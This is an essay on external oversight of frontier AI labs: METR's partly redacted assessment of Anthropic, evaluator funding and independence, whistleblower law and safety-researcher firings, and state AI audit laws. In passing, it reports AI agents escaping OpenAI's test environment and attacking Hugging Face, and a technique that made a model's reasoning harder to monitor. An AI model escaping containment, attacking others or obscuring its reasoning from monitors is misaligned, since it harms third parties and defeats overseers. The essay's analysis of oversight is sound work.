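METR's donors paid for the staff, and Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR used most of the tokens to analyse data.

METR had exceptional access. It saw measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

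METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

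This is close to the arrangement that Brundage and his colleagues proposed for auditors. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is also sensible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help every competitor. But the cuts would also suit Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell how much of the material was truly dangerous to publish. METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can more easily trust an expert's word that a number is in a file than an expert's judgment of what an ambiguous number means. It would help to have a second evaluator with the same access review the evidence, much as PCAOB inspectors reread an accountant's files. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence themselves.

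METR could do no more than publish its disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its public risk report that August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was less confident in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but that Anthropic also called it plausible that the company had already exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed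 the threshold.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic had other reasons to be careful in a legal document for investors. Either way, the public learned about the gap between the two versions of the August report only because an outsider had read both.

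### METR's rules on money

METR takes no fees from AI companies for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. The credits it spent on the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth about $400,000. OpenAI could not have had its enormous records analysed without them, so they were hardly a bribe. But an evaluator that relies on free credits would have to find a lot of money if a company stopped providing them.

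METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, a change that matters more as those employees grow rich on their shares.

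METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding programme at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and funds with ties to effective altruism. The British government's AI Security Institute has also given it money, and the European Commission's AI Office pays it for technical help.

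### FTX, Coefficient Giving and the Center for AI Policy

Philanthropy has been an unreliable way to keep evaluators independent. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety. By September its Future Fund had committed more than $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. ARC, then METR's parent, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

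FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, most of the $580 million that Scott Alexander had mentioned. For a few months, the same fortune funded both the parent of a leading evaluator and a developer that the evaluator might evaluate.

After the collapse the field relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with links to effective altruism that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the online magazine Transformer, reports that since January 2024 Coefficient had given more than $205 million, or roughly $100 million a year, to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its main funder.

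Other figures suggest that funding for research kept growing. The Audacious Project gave METR about $17 million in 2024. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times the combined target. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received $8.5 million in general support from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page. These sums overlap and may cover different numbers of years, so they can't be added up to get a total for the field, but they make it hard to argue that donors have defunded AI-safety research.

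Some groups did lose their funding. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group founded in 2023, lobbied Congress for a strict law that would have required licences for the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations because the field's usual donors would not pay for it to continue. It closed that year, while organisations that measured AI were growing quickly. Coefficient had granted Epoch $8.5 million only a month before the appeal, so there was money for AI work. Donors may have judged the group ineffective or thought its law had no chance of passing, and American tax rules also make it awkward for private foundations to pay for lobbying.

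### Company money or like-minded donors

An evaluator that charges companies has a reason to please them, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Relying on donations lets an evaluator risk offending companies, but it needs donors who care enough about dangerous AI to pay for tests, and such people tend to have strong opinions about the danger already. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values, according to Transformer, so nonprofits have few other sources of funding.

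Transformer describes the result as a tight circle of people who share funders, offices and friends. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations close to effective altruism. Christiano, whose centre gave rise to METR, later became head of safety at CAISI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The article warns that people who all expect a catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence the same way, though it does not accuse any of them of bad faith. It cites a paper comparing research on scheming AI with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour.

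The comparison is a useful warning about METR's account of why agents attacked Hugging Face, because that account relies on interpreting text the agents produced. The comparison has little bearing on the 70,000 messages or the attack itself. METR also doesn't seem to always find what its donors fear. In its randomised trial, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that gave comfort to sceptics. Mowshowitz writes that before the November assessment, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

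Donors probably have more influence on which questions METR asks than on the answers it reaches. Its stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. Someone who worries mainly about discrimination or lost jobs could accept every METR result and still think the money should have gone elsewhere.

Kevin Bass (2026) made a cruder charge on social media, claiming that METR depends financially on Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, although the list is incomplete. Indirect ties are harder to rule out. For instance, Jane Street bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, and people who work there give to METR. A donor who owns a small part of a developer has much less control over METR's findings than a developer that funded METR would have, but METR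 could settle more of the argument by publishing how much each donor gives and any large holdings those donors have in AI companies.

### Whether METR can check a company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators such as METR, comparing them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job.

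On independence, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with a client's managers would generally have to step aside. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses any that remain. Anthropic has its own rule, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should not own shares in it. Friendships are much harder to regulate than shares, especially in a field where most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked with one another.

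METR largely agrees about staffing. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes someone at METR as saying that it and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. The November assessment took only about half a person-year of work. The new $71 million will help, but METR has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies, which can offer far higher pay. It also has to protect what the companies show it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

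Gyges is right about authority, which donors cannot give METR. A bank cannot turn away its government supervisors, but an AI company can end METR's access or attach conditions to it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic chose to block. The terms for the November work were better, because METR could at least disclose that there had been redactions. Access also depends on employees feeling free to talk. One of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

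A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong forum version of the Hugging Face report, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested a law requiring companies to admit them after any sufficiently serious incident. Air-crash investigators don't need an airline's invitation, so they can write a harsh report without worrying that they will be kept out of the next investigation.

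## Employees who take safety concerns outside the company

Outside evaluators can only ask for the right files if they know the files exist, and often an employee has to tell them. Employees see unreleased models, test results left out of system cards, and the arguments over whether to release a model. METR relied partly on staff interviews for its November study of Anthropic. But an employee who talks to outsiders without permission risks dismissal, a lawsuit and often the loss of very valuable shares.

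American law gives little protection to employees who take safety concerns outside the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Suppose that before the July attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee had noticed that agents could escape from the company's test environment and had warned a government agency. A badly secured test isn't obviously illegal, so it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employee. A federal statute protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees.

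### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Most people who left OpenAI said much less, partly because the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret, as the news site Vox revealed that month. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

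Altman admitted that the exit documents had mentioned "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was changing them. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then dropped the ban on criticism and released most former employees from it. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law had given him little protection.

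In June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested financial benefits.
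2. It would provide an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The second principle is the most useful for external oversight, because an independent organisation could check an employee's claim without publishing the company's secrets. The fourth is much harder for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and an employee who was mistaken could not take the information back.

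Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's safety, but less fair to the signatories, since they were complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

### What the new laws would protect

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate bill would protect workers across the AI industry who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has narrower protections that apply only to frontier developers. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 includes a third set of protections, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary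 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

| | Whom it protects | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company who can act |
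| California's SB 53 (in force) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's other rules | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company who can act |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal AI law | Recipients inside and outside the company |

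California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for protection. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* adds that the harm must also come from a short list of causes, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control. This part of the law probably wouldn't protect an employee who thought a chatbot was endangering children one at a time. But SB 53 applies to contracts as well as company policies, so a developer can't avoid it by having staff sign broad confidentiality agreements.

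The Senate bill has stronger remedies. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department did not rule within 180 days, sue in federal court before a jury. A worker who won would get the job back and double the lost pay. The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation workers. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

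Employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

Grassley and a Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, offered nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but want to close three gaps. Their co-author Karl Koch runs a nonprofit that advises employees of AI companies.

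The proposals would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but would not punish it for imposing one. A congressional watchdog reported in March that employees may keep quiet because they don't know that an agreement is unenforceable. In finance, the SEC can penalise a company merely for using a contract that discourages people from reporting to the SEC, and one company paid $18 million.

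The proposals also don't clearly treat the loss of equity as retaliation. Many AI employees can sell shares only when their company arranges a sale, so the company can still pressure them long after they leave. Kokotajlo faced this kind of pressure, and a court might take years to decide whether the proposed laws covered it.

The last gap affects outside testers, because the Senate bill covers only people whom a company pays for their work. METR takes no fees from developers, so a company that cut off METR's staff for reporting a danger would apparently not violate the bill. METR's staff would have less protection than paid contractors because of the same independence that makes their findings more credible. AIWI, Koch's organisation, also points out that the bill does not cover employees who report violations of state AI laws.

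The federal drafts could affect California's protections too. The June draft would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models, possibly including SB 53's whistleblower section. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would block new state duties on a list of subjects that does not include whistleblowing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him privately they were afraid. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly if they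 stopped. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Views are a poor measure of readership, but politicians noticed the thread. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a Semafor report that senators from both parties were working on a safety bill largely because of the resignation. A coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. In the letter, posted by ARI (2026), the coalition demanded compulsory independent audits but did not include whistleblower protection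 in its list of minimum requirements.

Anthropic did not try to discredit Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. These replies make Coxon's description of the mood inside Anthropic more believable, though they don't show that the fears are correct.

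Coxon released no documents and accused nobody of a particular crime, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. His thread could alarm the public, but it gave an evaluator no specific test or safeguard to examine. It was also outside the new protections, because neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists the general public as a recipient. SB 53 probably didn't cover Coxon at all, because his job was to train models, not to manage their risks. The Senate bill might have protected him if he had taken his warning to Congress and if a general warning about a race counted as a warning of a "specific" danger.

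### The OpenAI firings

About three weeks later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and on 9 October the company publicly defended the firings.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job".

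Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an effort to get AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable by human monitors. He said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

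Wang co-wrote the 2020 report on checking developers' claims and later coined the term "pacing", which AI company staff used in a July letter asking for slower development. She said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

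OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that some of it did involve that work. OpenAI also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to admit outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

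Employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to publish the results of a personnel investigation, so OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't show that it had none. The researchers also have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. The two sides mainly disagree about whether there was a clear rule to break. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but according to the letter, the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the rules as they stood that summer, without revealing anything about the three researchers.

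Whatever the reason for the firings, they may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. A researcher who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can be safe only by telling evaluators less than the rules allow.

### Secrecy and a protected channel to evaluators

AI companies have good reasons to keep their safeguards and training methods secret, and leaks can also set back safety work. In September The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made its reasoning harder to monitor. The three researchers deny leaking the story and say the article undermined their attempt to get companies to jointly limit such techniques. If a company couldn't dismiss people for leaking, it would probably tell its safety staff less.

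Those reasons are strong arguments against publication, but much weaker ones against telling an evaluator whom the company invited and who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Yet neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill lists private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. If Korbak had reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would probably have protected him for telling California's attorney general, but it would not have protected him for giving METR the same information.

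Whistleblower laws protect someone who reports a danger or a violation, so adding METR to the list would not be enough. Korbak's job was mostly to answer an investigator's questions, and an evaluator needs truthful answers to routine questions as well as alarming ones. A useful channel would protect this ordinary cooperation. The company and the evaluator would agree in advance which secrets were off limits, such as model weights or customers' data, and employees could discuss anything else without asking permission each time.

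Such a channel would have made little difference to Wang, whose dismissal concerned an email account. It would have helped Balesni only with contacts who were evaluators, not with those at other companies. It would have helped Korbak most, because although OpenAI could still have fired him for sending METR something he wasn't allowed to share, a burden of proof like the Senate bill's would have required the company to identify what he sent.

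## The audit requirement in state laws: California, New York and Illinois

METR has had access to AI companies only when they agreed to it. A law can require a company to hire an auditor, and US state legislators have put that requirement in several bills since 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one, SB 1047. Legislators in California and New York removed the requirement from two others, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, before passing them. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which was enacted in July 2026 and requires companies there to start hiring auditors in 2028.

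| Bill | Fate | Who has the main duties | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train | Every year from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, where a violation did harm or imminently threatened it |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million | None | $1 million per violation |
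| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | The same | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | The same | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What SB 1047's auditor would have checked

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer, before it began training a large model, to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", defined as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure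 or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

An outside auditor would have checked once a year whether the company had complied with all of these duties. Confirming that it had run the tests it promised would have been fairly simple. But the auditor would also have had to judge whether the company had taken reasonable care and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and there was no agreed standard for either.

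The bill required a state agency to write binding rules for audits by 1 January 2027, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The board would have included an expert in AI safety, an expert in weapons of mass destruction, someone from the AI industry and someone from the open-source community, none of them with a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But companies would have needed auditors during 2026, and the rules could have arrived a year later.

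The auditor would have seen unredacted documents. The company would then have published the auditor's report without trade secrets or dangerous information, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but only if the violation had done harm or imminently threatened public safety. If a company merely skipped its audit, the attorney general could have asked a court to order one but could not have claimed those fines.

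Earlier versions of the bill went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, describes a new state entity, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the development of these models. Lawmakers removed the division in August to meet complaints about a new bureaucracy. They kept the board, but its main job was to approve rules that another agency wrote.

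### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it (Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Some prominent Democrats also opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress and thought it would damage American AI, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The State Assembly nevertheless passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, though JURIST gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15.

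In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for a law. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve or no role for a state. He did not mention the audit.

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it picked out models by their size and cost and ignored where people used them. He complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A company whose large model only summarised emails would have had to comply with the whole bill, but the duties concerned only mass casualties and enormous damage, so the company would have had little to do beyond showing that its model was harmless. Rules about use would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during the company's own tests.

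Newsom also warned that the bill might give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He was right that computing power is a crude guide to danger, but that is a reason to cover more models. Yet exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts more companies. He may have found a crude threshold more tolerable in a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents than in one that could keep a model off the market.

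Three groups that supported the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied to Newsom in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards Newsom described mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair account of the safety protocol, but the bill would also have banned releasing an unreasonably risky model. This was a much bigger demand because it would have let a court second-guess a company's decision to release.

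### California and New York settle for disclosure

SB 53, the law California enacted in 2025, was close to Mowshowitz's description. Wiener wrote this bill too, and a July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature passed it that September without them. New York's RAISE Act also originally included an annual third-party audit requirement, which its sponsors dropped before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then obtained further changes that brought it closer to California's law.

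Newsom's veto probably made sponsors in both states more cautious, even though he had not objected to audits. Audits cost money and give outsiders access to a company, so they were an obvious concession to make for a governor's signature. The July version of SB 53 put off audits until 2030, which suggests that Wiener already doubted whether enough auditors would be ready sooner.

The duties that remained are similar in California and New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days. With each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders contributed to them. It must report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent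 danger. New York also requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them.

A company has to say whether outsiders tested its model, but it can comply by saying that none did. The laws still improve on voluntary promises. Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which the company could once have quietly ignored. But violations are hard to detect. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, its own employees are best placed to know, and SB 53 protects only some of them if they report it.

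### Illinois brings the audit back

Daniel Didech, a Democrat in the Illinois House, proposed third-party audits of large AI developers in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. He then sponsored SB 315 in the House, and Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. SB 315 had little of the trouble that SB 1047 met. The Senate adopted four amendments on 21 May 2026 and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it six days later by 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the Republican leaders of both chambers among its sponsors.

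Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July. According to the Daily Herald, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York together made up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so companies would find it hard to stay out of all three. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law".

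Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to write a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, and a company has at least 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer before the audit duty applies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must comply. The law also covers other developers with comparable models and more than $500 million in revenue.

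The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on what the auditor finds. SB 1047 left such matters to later regulations. The Illinois rule would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, but it would not stop a competitor such as OpenAI from doing so. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would also allow this. The act does not require independent directors to choose the auditor, as American stock exchanges do for financial audits, so the managers who wrote the safety framework may also pick the person who checks it.

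Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read the files on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits could slow an audit, but METR also accepted restrictions, and it had no legal right to the files.

The auditor must write a report covering any important departures from the law's requirements, the company's internal controls, the audit method, the kind of information examined, and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a copy and a summary. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it generally has to explain why. The attorney general receives the same redacted version, which makes this requirement weaker than SB 1047, under which the attorney general could have read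 everything. An official will probably need a subpoena to check whether a company has redacted an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

A company can still release a model after a bad audit report. But it can be liable for up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, and $3 million for each later violation, so an auditor's finding could lead to a fine. The same penalties apply if the company skips the audit, which is a clearer sanction than SB 1047 offered. Only the attorney general can sue. Three million dollars is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, which might worry more about the published finding.

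The audit in Illinois's SB 315 checks whether a company complies with the act's rules on its framework and disclosures. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) overstates this when it describes a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that their processes work as intended. The act lists ten subjects the framework must address, such as security, internal use and the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, but it does not say where the thresholds should be. A company could set its threshold at a model that can design a new plague without any human help, follow its framework, and get a clean report, whereas an auditor under SB 1047 could have said that the threshold was unreasonable.

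With the narrower audit, the auditor at least doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Because the framework and the audit report are both public, outside experts can criticise a weak commitment that the auditor had to pass.

### Start-ups

Opponents of SB 1047 often said it threatened start-ups. The early text had no minimum cost, so it might have covered more and more companies as computing got cheaper. Amendments addressed this by adding the $100 million threshold, and a $10 million threshold for companies that fine-tune an existing large model, meaning that they train it further. After that, a start-up spending $5 million to adapt someone else's model had no duties as a developer under the bill.

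The amended bill could still have covered a young company with rich investors and few sales. The $500 million revenue test in the later laws almost completely removes this objection. A $500,000 audit, which is within the range the Chamber of Commerce gave in 2023, would cost the smallest company that needs one 0.1% of its revenue. A thorough audit might cost ten times as much, which would still be only 1%.

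The revenue test creates a different problem because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could train the world's most capable model without having to be audited. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents in Illinois, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, whether or not its developer has customers. SB 1047 was better designed on this point, and legislators could fix the later laws by requiring audits of developers with either high revenue or very high spending on training.

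### Open models

The objection about open models was stronger. A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so opponents asked how it could comply with a requirement to be able to shut the model down. The final text of SB 1047 addressed this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls. It also treated a company as a developer, with its own duties, if the company spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing power.

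But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's changes would not make the model unreasonably dangerous, and training a published model to stop refusing harmful requests costs little. In effect, a company publishing weights would have had to show that the model was acceptable without its safeguards. Most models in 2024 would have met that standard. A later model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen might not have, however carefully the company had trained it to refuse, while a competitor that kept its weights private could have relied on the same safeguards and released its model.

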